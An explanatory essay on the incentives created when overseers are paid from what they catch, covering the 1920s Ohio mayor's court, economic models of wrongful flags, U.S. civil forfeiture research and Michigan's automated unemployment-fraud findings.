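# Paying overseers from what an automated system catches

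## How pay changes what an overseer catches and corrects

Many oversight systems pay the overseer out of what it catches. Some police forces keep property they seize, some contractors take a percentage of the overpayments they find, and some software companies reward outsiders for each flaw they report. The overseer is the person, agency or company that decides what to do about a possible violation. People look harder when finding something earns them money, but a mistaken accusation often earns them as much as a correct one, provided nobody overturns it. Most of the evidence comes from overseers who check people, such as taxpayers, drivers and patients. Much less comes from overseers who check AI systems, although anyone who hires monitors for those systems has to decide how to pay them.

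A village court in Ohio paid its officials this way in the 1920s. The mayor of North College Hill, population 1,104, tried liquor cases without a jury under the state's Prohibition law. The mayor received the costs of the case for each conviction, $12 in the case of a defendant named Tumey, and nothing for an acquittal. Deputy marshals and detectives earned 15% of the fine for securing the evidence, and the prosecuting lawyer earned 10%. They could bring in suspects from anywhere in Hamilton County, which had more than half a million inhabitants. In less than eight months of 1923, the court collected over $20,000 in fines, and the mayor made $696.35 on top of a salary. A higher court could overrule the mayor on the evidence only if the error was gross enough to suggest a mistake, bias or wilful disregard of duty.

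In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Tumey. It accepted that some mayors would not let $12 sway them, but objected to any procedure offering "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge".

Paying overseers this way can change their tolerance of wrongful accusations, their audit intensity (how many cases they examine, and which ones) and their willingness to correct mistakes. In North College Hill, the mayor lost $12 if he doubted the evidence enough to acquit. The detectives had good reason to search the county for liquor and little reason to look for anything else, and nobody on the payroll gained from reopening a conviction.

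### Flags, errors and reversals

Many modern overseers find suspects with a detector, as the village did with its detectives. A detector is any system, automated or not, that marks cases as possible violations. A flag is a case that the detector or the overseer treats as a violation. A wrongful flag, which statisticians call a false positive, is a flagged case that was not a violation. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, the level of suspicion at which a case becomes a flag. Lowering the threshold flags more real violations and more innocent cases, and the mix depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are violations.

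Suppose an overseer runs 10,000 cases through a detector and 200 of them are violations, a base rate of 2%. At a low threshold, the detector flags 90% of the violations and 5% of the other cases. At a high threshold, it flags 70% of the violations and 1% of the other cases.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 60 |
| Wrongful flags | 490 | 98 |
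| All flags | 670 | 238 |
| Wrongful share of all flags | 73% | 41% |

Because the 5% error rate applies to 9,800 innocent cases, wrongful flags outnumber correct ones by more than two to one. Raising the threshold spares 392 innocent people but lets 40 more violators go. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm a violation does and how much a wrongful flag hurts the person flagged. An overseer paid per flag would receive 432 fewer payments.

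Review and appeal should undo some of the wrongful flags. The reversal rate is the share of flags that somebody overturns, and it depends heavily on which flags are counted. Suppose 60 of the 490 wrongly flagged people appeal, 49 of them win, and nobody else appeals. The reversal rate is 82% among contested flags, which makes the detector look very unreliable, but 7% among all 670 flags, which makes it look respectable. For an overseer deciding whether to let a wrongful flag through, the relevant figure is the chance that it will be overturned, which is 49 in 490, or 10%.

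### Ways to pay an overseer

Five arrangements cover most of the ground.

- A contingency fee is a percentage of the money recovered or saved. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted treatment review pays its contractors on this basis.
- Retained penalties are fines or seized property that stay with the body that imposed or took them. The individual officer may pocket nothing.
- A bounty is a reward to an outsider for each accepted report of a violation or flaw.
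- Fees from the party overseen, as when a company pays its own auditor, pull the other way, since a flag may cost the overseer a customer.
- Fixed funding is a budget that does not depend on how much the overseer catches.

Real schemes mix these forms of pay. In North College Hill, the detectives worked for something close to a contingency fee, the mayor received a flat sum per conviction, and the village kept half of every fine. The village's share can matter even when nobody takes a cut. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), which FindLaw summarises, the Supreme Court found that a mayor responsible for village finances could not fairly try traffic cases when his court's fines and fees supplied a substantial part of the village's money.

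Lemos and Minzner (2014), in *For-Profit Public Enforcement*, argue that even agencies with fixed funding, which hand every dollar they recover to the treasury, may still seek large recoveries because dollars are easy to count and good for an agency's reputation. They think the incentive is strongest when an agency keeps the proceeds, and that such an agency brings more cases, prefers money to court orders that would stop the conduct, and competes with other agencies for lucrative targets. But they also think a share of the proceeds may usefully motivate an agency that does far too little.

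### What a wrongful flag earns

A little arithmetic makes the temptation precise. Let V be the sum at stake in a case and s the overseer's share of it. Let k be the cost of making the flag, r the chance that someone reverses a wrongful one, and F any penalty the overseer then pays beyond losing its fee. With probability 1 − r the flag stands and the overseer keeps sV. With probability r it falls, the overseer hands back the fee (an arrangement called clawback) and pays F. It spends k either way. A wrongful flag is therefore worth, on average,

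(1 − r)sV − k − rF.

Suppose an overseer receives 25% of a $1,000 case, flagging costs $20, and a wrongful flag has a 10% chance of being reversed, with no penalty beyond clawback of the fee. The overseer keeps the $250 fee nine times in ten, so a wrongful flag earns $205 on average after the $20 cost. Without clawback it would earn $230, so clawback reduces the value of a wrongful flag by only $25. For clawback alone to make wrongful flags unprofitable here, reviewers would have to reverse more than 92% of them.

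A correct flag that nobody reverses earns $230. An overseer that cares only about money and can flag every suspicious case will do so whether or not the case is real, so it has no reason to spend any money finding out. At these rates, the overseer earns $141,850 at the low threshold in the table and $52,290 at the high one. About 70% of the larger sum comes from wrongful flags.

The average wrongful flag earns the overseer money until the penalty F reaches $2,050. At that point the overseer neither gains nor loses from mistakes on average, but it still prefers the low threshold because of the 40 extra violations. It gains from being careful only when F is higher. With F at $4,000, a wrongful flag costs the overseer $195 on average, and it does best to flag a case only when it thinks the chance of a real violation is above about 46%.

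That result depends on r. If the chance of reversal drops from 10% to 5%, a wrongful flag earns $17.50 even with the same $4,000 penalty, and the overseer can again profit from flagging everything. Each percentage point cut from r earns the overseer another 1% of sV + F per wrongful flag, so a heavier penalty also raises the reward for keeping appeals rare. An overseer that runs its own review process can discourage appeals in many ways without breaking a rule, such as setting short deadlines, sending notices that do not explain the accusation, letting queues grow long, or demanding documents that few people keep. Often it need do nothing, since many people will pay a small sum rather than fight it. A back-check, in which someone independent re-examines a random sample of the overseer's decisions, is harder to suppress because it does not depend on the accused complaining.

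Automation matters mainly because it lowers k, the cost of each flag. If a flag costs $20 and has a 10% chance of being reversed, a wrongful flag is profitable only when the sum at stake exceeds about $89. If a detector cuts the cost to $1, that threshold falls to under $5. Smaller cases then become profitable to flag, and those are the ones people are least likely to contest.

The formula leaves out conscience, professional pride and the criminal law, all of which restrain real overseers. In the formula, fixed funding (s = 0) discourages wrongful flags by making them a pure loss, but it also discourages correct flags, which cost k and earn nothing. Money then gives the overseer no reason to catch anyone. The economists who first studied paying enforcers by results had a related worry about salaried officials.

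### The economists' dispute

The modern argument begins with Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), whose main concern was bribery. If a salaried inspector catches someone facing a $1,000 fine, the inspector gains little or nothing by reporting it and the offender loses $1,000, so both do better if the offender pays a bribe of a few hundred dollars. Becker and Stigler proposed letting private people and firms investigate and prosecute, and keep the whole fine if they succeed. An enforcer who stands to collect $1,000 will not accept less to look away, and the offender has no reason to offer more. They also wanted enforcers who lost a case to reimburse the defendant's legal expenses. This is a penalty F in the formula above, but it applies only when the accused fights and wins.

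Their remedy for bribery requires the reward to equal the fine. In *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, Garoupa and Klerman (2010) explain that a smaller reward makes room for bribes again, while a larger one makes it worthwhile to pay people to break the law. They give an English example of the second problem. Under a 1744 statute, anyone who handed a beggar to a magistrate received ten shillings, while the beggar faced a few days in a house of correction. Some beggars thought the stay was worth a few shillings, so they agreed to commit vagrancy and split the reward with the person who turned them in.

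Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that enforcers who keep the fine will enforce too much. They start from the standard view in the economics of crime that deterrence depends roughly on the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. A $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of capture deters about as well as a $100 fine that every offender pays, and it needs far fewer investigators. A government that wants cheap deterrence therefore sets fines high and catches few people. But a private enforcer earns $1,000 from each conviction. If a conviction costs $300 to produce, the enforcer makes a $700 profit, and new firms enter until the average conviction costs as much as the fine. The chance of capture then rises well above the 10% the government wanted.

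The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, had repeatedly told Congress that another dollar spent on enforcement would bring in far more than a dollar of tax. A profit-seeking firm would have kept spending on audits until an extra dollar brought in only a dollar. Landes and Posner saw the agency's tight budget as a rough way of stopping short of that point. They defended official discretion on similar grounds. Laws nearly always forbid some conduct that lawmakers never meant to reach. Police or building inspectors can quietly let it pass, whereas an enforcer working for profit pursues every case that yields more than it costs.

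Landes and Posner acknowledged the theorem's limits. It compares private enforcers with an ideal public agency, but actual agencies may be lazy or corrupt. The obvious fix, paying enforcers less than the full fine, brings back the bribery that Becker and Stigler wanted to prevent. Anyone choosing the overseer's share s faces the same tradeoff, at least where the overseer can make a private deal with the accused.

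Landes and Posner doubted that private enforcers would commit more abuses than public ones. They acknowledged that a private enforcer is paid for each conviction, whether or not the person is guilty, and that it could raise its income by inventing an offence, prosecuting the wrong person for a real one, luring someone into a crime, or waiting for an attempt to become a completed offence, which pays more. But they argued that framing an innocent person is usually a poor investment, because the same spending is more likely to convict someone who is guilty, and that public officers commit the same abuses.

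That defence depends on the accused being able to fight the case in court. In the terms used here, k and r must both be high for wrongful flags. The defence is much weaker for a notice that costs a dollar to generate by computer and stands unless the recipient objects in time.

The reassurance looks too strong even in court. From 1692 the English state paid £40 for the conviction of a highway robber, and from 1720 to 1752, with some gaps, it added £100 for robberies in and around London. In *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*, Clayton and Shoemaker (2022) found that prosecutions for highway robbery at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, were more than two-thirds higher when the £100 reward was on offer than when it had lapsed. Some of that rise may reflect more robbery, since the government offered the money when robbery seemed to be increasing.

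Verdicts shifted too. Between 1720 and 1751, juries convicted 52.8% of accused highway robbers on the full charge, the only verdict that earned the reward, compared with 32.6% for all offences. But the total conviction rate for the rewarded crimes, including convictions on reduced charges, was not unusually high. Clayton and Shoemaker take this to mean that jurors stayed sceptical about guilt, while prosecutors and witnesses pushed for the verdict that earned the reward. One veteran officer told Parliament in 1816 that his colleagues could often tip the outcome when a case was evenly balanced.

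Jonathan Wild in the early 1720s and Stephen McDaniel's gang in 1754 went further, staging crimes and getting innocent men convicted to collect the rewards. Nobody can now tell what share of the extra convictions was wrongful, but the rewards were evidently enough to lead some people to frame others for crimes that could carry the death penalty.

Polinsky (1980), in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, challenged the over-enforcement result by arguing that private enforcers can also enforce too little. A private enforcer has to cover its costs out of fines. Where a violation does great harm, the best policy may be to deter almost everyone, but an enforcer that did so would have hardly anyone left to fine. Private firms will therefore stop well short of that point, even if they can do the work more cheaply than the state.

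In Polinsky's worked example, private enforcers can catch too many violators or too few, depending on the harm. The example caps the fine at the offender's whole wealth and assumes that catching every violator would cost a quarter of society's income. Once the harm is large enough for the government to use private enforcers at all, competing enforcers catch 75% of violators and a single enforcer catches 37.5%. If each violation does damage equal to 70% of the offender's wealth, an ideal agency with the same costs would catch 45%, so competing enforcers catch too many. Once the damage passes 125% of that wealth, the ideal agency would catch everyone, so both private arrangements catch too few. The example therefore supports Landes and Posner's claim of overenforcement for a range of lesser harms and Polinsky's claim of underenforcement for grave ones.

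Raising the reward fixes the shortfall only when enforcers compete, because each small firm ignores the effect of its own work on the supply of offenders. A monopolist takes that effect into account, and in Polinsky's example no bounty is large enough to get it to catch more than half of the offenders. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later paper on the theory of monitoring, argues that enforcers rewarded by the number of detections foresee that strong deterrence will cut their income, so paying them this way may never produce a high level of monitoring. A contractor with the exclusive right to check a region or programme therefore has a reason to avoid cheap preventive steps, such as clearer rules or early warnings, that would leave it with fewer violations to find.

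Polinsky's enforcers, however, catch only real violators, while actual overseers can also earn money by flagging innocent people. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with a low threshold, suppose deterrence cuts violations by three-quarters, from 200 to 50. Correct flags drop from 180 to 45, but wrongful flags rise slightly, to just under 500, because more people are innocent. If clawback is the only sanction, the overseer's income falls by only about a fifth, and more than nine-tenths of what remains comes from flagging people who did nothing wrong.

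## Police forces that keep what they seize

Researchers can test these arguments by comparing American police forces that have more to gain from seizing property with forces that have less. Most states let police keep property they take from people suspected of crime, but the share they keep and the ease of taking it vary by state.

### How civil forfeiture works

Police take property through civil forfeiture, a legal action against the property rather than its owner. American governments long used it mainly in customs and shipping cases, where the owner of a ship or cargo might be out of reach. In the 1970s and 1980s, Congress extended it to the drug trade. From 1984, Congress let law enforcement agencies keep the proceeds, to encourage more drug policing.

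A forfeiture starts when an officer has probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that cash, a car or a house played a part in a crime. Nobody has to be convicted, charged or even arrested, and police sometimes treat a large amount of cash as suspicious in itself. The owner then has a short time to object. If nobody does, the government normally keeps the property without a hearing. If the owner objects, the government usually has to show only that a link to crime is more likely than not. An owner who says that someone else committed the crime often has to prove their innocence, and has no right to a free lawyer.

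Kelly (2021) describes what happened to Stephanie Wilson, a nursing student in Detroit. In January 2019, police stopped her moments after she had picked up her former boyfriend, who was addicted to drugs. They found no drugs and arrested nobody, but they took her car. She missed the 20-day deadline for objecting and lost it for good. In June they took its replacement, again without finding drugs, and told her she could have it back for $1,800, nearly twice what she had paid for it, plus towing and storage fees.

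Most owners of seized property never go before a judge. Across 21 states with data, the median cash forfeiture was $1,276, which a lawyer's bill could easily exceed. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) gives the example of Illinois, where owners who contest a forfeiture must usually post a bond of $100 or 10% of the property's value, whichever is greater, and pay the government's legal fees if they lose. Because so many owners give up, an officer's roadside judgement that there is probable cause is often enough for the property to be forfeited.

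In the earlier formula, the chance of reversal r is low and the penalty F is close to zero. A force that loses a case generally just returns the property. Some laws make the government pay a winning owner's legal fees, but the money may come from the general treasury instead of the police budget. Federal lawyers have returned property and dropped a case they were about to lose, then argued that the owner had not won and was owed no fees.

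Kelly counted 44 states that gave law enforcement some or, in many cases, all of the proceeds from seized property. Police chiefs value this money partly because they can spend it with little supervision. The chief in Columbia, Missouri, compared it to "pennies from heaven". In 2012, fines and forfeitures together equalled 15% of police operating costs on average, according to Makowsky and colleagues, and nearly a third in the tenth of departments that relied on them most.

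A few states try to remove the incentive by sending the money elsewhere, but local police can often avoid these laws through a federal programme called equitable sharing. They can seize property in a joint investigation with a federal agency, or seize it alone and ask the agency to "adopt" the case. The federal government then forfeits the property under federal law and returns up to 80% of the proceeds. It requires the police to spend that money on law enforcement, even where state law would have sent it to schools. North Carolina has no civil forfeiture under state law and gives its forfeiture proceeds to schools. Yet Kelly reported in an earlier study, from 2019, that the state's police agencies were collecting more than $11 million a year through the federal programme.

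The Justice Department stopped nearly all adoptions in 2015 and restored them in 2017. The number of payments for adopted cases fell from 5,111 in 2014 to 1,034 in 2016. But joint investigations, which had always been the larger part of the programme, still produced more than 44,000 payments in 2016.

### What the police really keep

A police force gains from its seizures only if the government that funds it leaves the rest of its budget alone. In *Finders Keepers*, Baicker and Jacobson (2004) examined whether county governments do so. They combined records of seizures under state law from Arizona, California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania with Justice Department figures for the 48 mainland states. They followed each county through the 1990s to see how its police budget changed in the year after a rise in seizures.

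For each dollar that police seized through the federal route, the county's allocation to police was $1.55 lower. When Baicker and Jacobson allowed for separate trends in each state, the cut shrank to 95 cents and was no longer statistically significant. Both figures are consistent with counties taking the whole gain. For seizures under state law, the cut was between 26 and 42 cents per dollar, but the margin of error included both no cut and a cut of the full dollar. Counties took back more when they were running deficits.

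Police may have seized more when they expected budget cuts, but this effect is far too small to explain the link between seizures and cuts. Baicker and Jacobson tested it using the timing of mayoral elections, since big cities spend more on police in election years for reasons that have little to do with crime. An extra dollar of police budget reduced seizures by only about 6 cents.

Police seemed to respond to the money they could actually keep. Where state law gave them an extra 10 percentage points of the proceeds, they seized about 19 cents more per resident under that law, and another 9 cents in states where counties took little back. These differences are large compared with average seizures under state law, which were only $1.14 per resident. A larger legal share was associated with more drug arrests only in the states where counties took little back. But the sharing rules did not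 change during the period, and the seizure figures come from five states, so some other difference between those states could account for part of the result.

Budget cuts do not always remove the incentive to seize property. If a county waits to see how much the police seize and then cuts their budget by the same amount, they gain nothing by seizing more. But if the county expects $100,000 of seizures next year and cuts the police budget by that much in advance, the police must seize $100,000 to make up the cut, and they keep every dollar beyond that. Their incentive is as strong as before, and they now also face a shortfall if they seize too little.

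Forces also choose between state and federal forfeiture law. Holcomb, Kovandzic and Williams (2011), in *Civil asset forfeiture, equitable sharing, and policing for profit*, examined average federal forfeiture payments in 2000–2004 to 563 police and sheriffs' departments with more than 100 officers. Departments received more federal money where state law gave them a smaller share of forfeitures, demanded stronger proof, or made the government disprove an owner's claim of innocence. These differences remained after adjusting for drug arrests, violent crime and region.

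The effect of the money was small and only weakly significant statistically. Among departments that received federal payments, those allowed to keep 25 percentage points more of the proceeds under state law received about 2 cents less per resident in federal money, or $10,000 a year less in a city of 500,000. The results for legal hurdles were clearer, which suggests that police care about how easily they will win as well as how much they will keep. A study by the think tank NCPA, which drew on Utah's decision to stop paying proceeds to police from 2001, also found more forfeiture in states with a lower burden of proof.

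The two studies are hard to reconcile. If counties take back every federal dollar, a department in a strict state has no financial reason to use the federal route. Officials in several such states told Baicker and Jacobson that police usually preferred the state route. Counties probably take back less than the highest estimate implies, and some chiefs probably prefer money they control to the same amount in a budget that someone else writes.

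### Where police look

A television crew in Nashville followed a drug task force working on Interstate 40. Smugglers took drugs east on the highway to Nashville and other cities and brought the cash back west. Records showed that officers had made ten times as many stops on the westbound side, where they were more likely to find money than drugs. Seizures and fines paid for the task force. According to Kelly, the head of its board conceded that the officers appeared to be going after the cash.

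Makowsky and colleagues looked for the same behaviour on a national scale, using arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states between 2002 and 2012. In 31 of those states, police could keep at least half of what they seized. The study tested whether local budget deficits affected arrests differently in these states than in the others, because the two groups differ in too many other ways for a comparison of arrest rates alone to prove much.

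Bigger deficits raised drug and drink-driving arrests of Black and Hispanic people in states where police kept what they seized, relative to states where they did not. Arrests of white people for those offences showed no clear difference. Prostitution arrests followed the pattern for all three groups. Arrests of Black and white people for violent crime, which produces little to seize, did not follow the pattern once drug arrests were taken into account.

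In Makowsky and colleagues' estimates, a deficit 10 percentage points larger went with roughly 12% fewer drug arrests of Black people where police could not keep the proceeds of seizures, and with almost no change where they could. The paper describes this as arrests rising when budgets are tight. It looks more as if most forces short of money cut back on drug arrests, while forces that earn from them carry on.

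The racial difference could have causes other than hostility, although Makowsky and colleagues do not rule hostility out. Police can watch a street market more easily than sales between friends in private homes, and Black sellers more often work in street markets. Poorer communities also have less money and political influence to fight bad arrests. Both explanations fit the formula, since the first lowers k, the cost of a flag, and the second lowers r.

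The comparison group included only five states and about a tenth of the observations. The statistical tests also treated counties as independent, although the rule on keeping proceeds varies only by state, so the results are probably less certain than they appear.

Kelly's two studies examine how forfeiture changes with unemployment, which strains local budgets. In the federal programme between 2004 and 2014, each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with 9.5% more seizures and an 8.5% rise in the value forfeited. In Arizona, Hawaii, Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota between 2005 and 2013, it was associated with about 12% more proceeds under state law, or 11% with federal money included, though these results were significant only at the 10% level. Unemployment might also push more people into selling drugs, which would give police more to seize. Kelly controlled for reported serious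 crime, but those figures exclude drug offences.

The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns and litigates against civil forfeiture, published both of Kelly's studies and partly funded Holcomb's. Holcomb and colleagues state that the institute's staff had no role in their design or conclusions. Baicker and Jacobson reached a similar view of police incentives without the institute's funding.

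### Whether it fights crime

Defenders of forfeiture say the revenue is incidental. They argue that taking a dealer's cash and car makes crime less profitable and removes the means to commit more, and that a criminal organisation can survive the arrest of its members more easily than the loss of its money. Jeff Sessions, the attorney general who restored adoptions in 2017, added that the proceeds buy bulletproof vests, overdose treatments and better training. Defenders see cases like Wilson's as regrettable exceptions.

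Some defenders of letting police keep a share of what they seize warn that police would do less without it. In 2019, a prosecutor's office in Hawaii opposed a reform bill, predicting that agencies would give forfeiture cases a lower priority. That may be a good reason to pay the agencies, since Congress wanted more drug enforcement, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that revenue is incidental.

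Kelly tested whether the money helps police solve crimes. In the federal programme, an extra $1,000 per officer was associated with 2.4 more solved crimes per 1,000 reported, compared with a typical rate of about 265, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the five states, the same sum under state law was associated with 7 fewer solved violent crimes and 2 more solved property crimes per 1,000. Police may have moved detectives from violent crime to drugs, but Kelly ran many tests, so a few such results could arise by chance. Neither study found any effect on four measures of drug use.

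Those tests provide little evidence on whether the threat of losing property deters crime. Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski (2017) studied that question in *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives*, using the 1984 federal law. Police in California, Illinois and New York had kept nothing under state law, so they stood to gain a great deal from the new programme. Police in Texas, Florida and Georgia already kept much of what they seized, so they stood to gain little. Crime fell by about 17% in the places where police gained, mainly through fewer thefts and burglaries.

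Drug arrests also rose by about 37%, while arrest rates for other crimes did not change. More people died on the roads, apparently because police spent less time enforcing traffic laws. These findings are the best evidence for the defenders, but they also show that paying police for one kind of work can draw them away from other work. They depend on the assumption that crime in places like New York and Texas would have followed similar paths without the law, which is a strong assumption for the late 1980s.

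In 2015, New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture and sent the proceeds of criminal forfeiture, which requires a conviction, to the state's general fund rather than to police. The chair of the state's sheriffs' association predicted a tenfold rise in money laundering and cash dealing by drug cartels. Researchers at the Institute for Justice (2024) analyzed nine years of monthly FBI data and found no significant change in crime or arrests relative to Colorado and Texas.

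The Institute for Justice's *Eliminating Civil Forfeiture Does Not Increase Crime* included arrests for possessing and selling drugs among its measures. The result is awkward for the institute as well as for the sheriffs, because if keeping the proceeds draws police towards drug arrests, ending the practice should have reduced those arrests. Perhaps the incentive mostly affects which cars police search, or perhaps one state is too small a sample to show the change.

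### What the Constitution forbids

Albuquerque, New Mexico's largest city, kept seizing cars under a local ordinance after the state's reform. In 2016 its police arrested Arlene Harjo's son for drunk driving and seized her car, which he had been using. She sued with the institute's help, and her case tested how far the Constitution restricts enforcers who profit from their work.

In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), a restaurant company tried to extend the Supreme Court's rulings on mayors in *Tumey* and *Ward*, which apply to people who judge cases, to those who bring them. The Labor Department had fined the company for breaking child labour rules, and the office that set the fines could use the money to cover its enforcement costs. The Court ruled for the government. It treated the official who set the fines as a kind of prosecutor, since a company that objected could have an independent administrative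 judge decide the case. The fines also came to less than 1% of the office's budget, and nobody's salary depended on them. The Court left open the possibility that a larger financial stake would be unconstitutional, but did not say how large it would have to be.

In 2018 a federal trial judge ruled that Albuquerque's forfeiture programme gave its officials an unconstitutional incentive to bring cases, because the programme could in practice spend what it raised with little control by the city council. The judge also ruled that the city could not make owners prove their innocence. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

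The reasoning in *Jerrico* relies on a neutral person deciding the case. When an owner misses the deadline to contest the seizure, often no neutral person decides it, and the agency that profits has in effect made the final decision. This is generally legal because the owner could have asked for a hearing.

### From traffic stops to automated flags

The risk of default decisions also applies to automated detectors, which can produce thousands of accusations in a day. Some of those accusations have also brought in penalties that the agency kept, as Michigan's automated findings of unemployment fraud did.

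An automated detector can check every record at almost no extra cost, so an agency steers enforcement by choosing which data to compare, which violations to program and where to set the threshold, rather than which lane of the highway to watch. A benefits agency that builds software to find overpayments, but none to find underpayments, has made much the same choice as the officers on Interstate 40.

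The police research is far less useful for predicting how many automated flags would be wrong. None of these studies measures the share of seizures that were mistaken. Makowsky and colleagues attribute extra drug arrests to retained money, but their findings don't show whether many of the people arrested were innocent. When an owner gives up trying to recover property, the records don't show whether the seizure was justified. Contested cases are a poor guide to the overall error rate because people with valuable property and good lawyers are more likely to fight.

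In 2017 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the department could not properly assess its use of forfeiture because it did not track the crimes connected with its agencies' seizures. An automated system can store the data and the rule behind every flag, which would give anyone doing a back-check the evidence they need.

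## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

Unlike the police studies, the Michigan case includes a count of how many flags failed on review. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system to accuse people of fraud, find them guilty and start collecting penalties. The money went into an account meant mainly for the agency's own running costs. Officials later reviewed more than 62,000 unappealed fraud penalties and cancelled about 70% of them. Critics blamed the errors on the agency's financial incentive, but the evidence for that is weaker than the size of the account suggests.

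### How the system found fraud

Unemployment insurance pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own. Someone who is overpaid because of an honest mistake has to repay the excess but has not committed fraud, which requires a deliberate falsehood.

The agency automated this judgement with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it bought for more than $47 million to replace 30-year-old software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS ran on "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules that agency officials drew up and a contractor coded.

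MiDAS compared claimants' records with what employers reported. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often by posting it to an online account that people had little reason to check once their benefits ended. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had lied on purpose, although it had no means of judging intent. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant also indicated that the error was unintentional.

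A finding of fraud added a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, depending on its size. The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and, if the claimant did not pay, took their tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo's former employer said that she had quit, which would have made her ineligible. An examiner opened a case in May 2014, nearly a year after her benefits ended, and the system posted a questionnaire to her account, which she did not answer. She later admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. In May 2015 the agency, using MiDAS, found that she had committed fraud and billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

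Other findings came from miscalculated earnings. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) describes the case of Kevin Grifka, an electrician who earned $9,407.13 at the start of a year before losing his job in early February. The agency divided that sum by the quarter's 13 weeks and concluded that he had earned $723.62 each week, including the weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits.

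MiDAS also searched claims going back six years, into the recession, when far more people were claiming. The agency established about 27,000 fraud cases in 2014, five times the number in a typical year, according to FOX 17's *Unemployment fraud investigation* (2015). *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* (2016) reported penalties of about $57 million. People who wanted to object had trouble reaching the agency. In one month of 2014, it failed to answer about 90% of more than 260,000 calls.

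### How many findings were wrong

Published error rates for MiDAS range from 44% to 93%, mainly because they cover different groups of cases.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated findings, reviewed by December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Findings with some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Fraud penalties that nobody appealed, announced August 2017 | more than 62,000 | about 70% |

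The first row, from The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016), amounts to nearly 21,000 wrong findings. The second, from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers about half of the 28,000 cases in which staff played some part. Undark gives 44% for such cases. The third, from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), amounts to about 44,000 reversals. If that total includes the fully automated findings, as seems likely, the agency reversed nearly 60% of the rest.

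OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a state audit in February 2016 found an error rate of 92%, because only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. That rate covers only people who appealed. It is close to the 93% by coincidence, but the similarity does suggest that people who never appealed often had cases as good as those who did.

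A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was innocent. In 72% of the reversals announced in May 2017, the agency had used the same wage averaging as in Grifka's case, a method the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reviewers threw out these findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and many employers did not, so some of the people cleared may have worked while claiming. The agency concluded that there had been no overpayment in only 5% of the reversals. The 93% is therefore best read as the share of automated findings that the agency could not support. Nobody has measured the share of people who had done nothing wrong, but it is probably lower.

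Intent is just as hard to determine afterwards. Kristen Mendyk, who sued alongside Cahoo, acknowledged reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. She later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

Automated cases are also hard to distinguish from staffed ones. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case, but the computer log showed the system moving it from pending to closed within seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Employees who did decide cases followed the same logic trees, which may explain why so many of their findings failed too.

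### Where the penalties went

Repaid benefits went back to the trust fund that pays unemployed people, while penalties and interest went to a penalty account within the agency's contingent fund. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936), the contingent fund helps pay for running the unemployment system and covers refunds of penalties collected in error. A 1989 law, *Securing automated systems for fraud control and collections division*, required the agency to run a fraud control programme with $1 million a year from the penalty account and provided another $425,000 from the account for automated systems. Penalties had therefore helped pay for the search for fraud for more than twenty years before MiDAS.

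The account grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to a reported $155 million in late 2016. Benjamin Gielczyk, an analyst for the state House of Representatives, listed the yearly figures in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (2019).

| Year to September | Income ($m) | Spending ($m) | Closing balance ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 3.1 |
| 2012 | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 2013 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 35.1 |
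| 2014 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 63.5 |
| 2015 | 47.7 | 1.1 | 110.0 |
| 2016 | 61.0 | 11.6 | 159.5 |
| 2017 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 159.9 |

MiDAS caused only part of this growth. The account also collects penalties and interest from employers who pay their contributions late, and Gielczyk says the amount taken from wrongly accused claimants is unknown. Income had been rising since 2010, well before the system started. The balance rose so steeply largely because the state spent little of the money. In the five years to September 2016, the account took in $183 million and paid out $27 million.

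By a rough calculation, the account would have received about $58 million less over the next three years if its income had stayed at the 2013 level. The state eventually announced $20.8 million in refunds, a little over a third of that amount.

Income peaked in the year to September 2016. The agency had stopped making automated findings before that year began, but it was still collecting on old ones. It took $5,983.71 from Mendyk's wages and tax refunds between May 2014 and July 2016.

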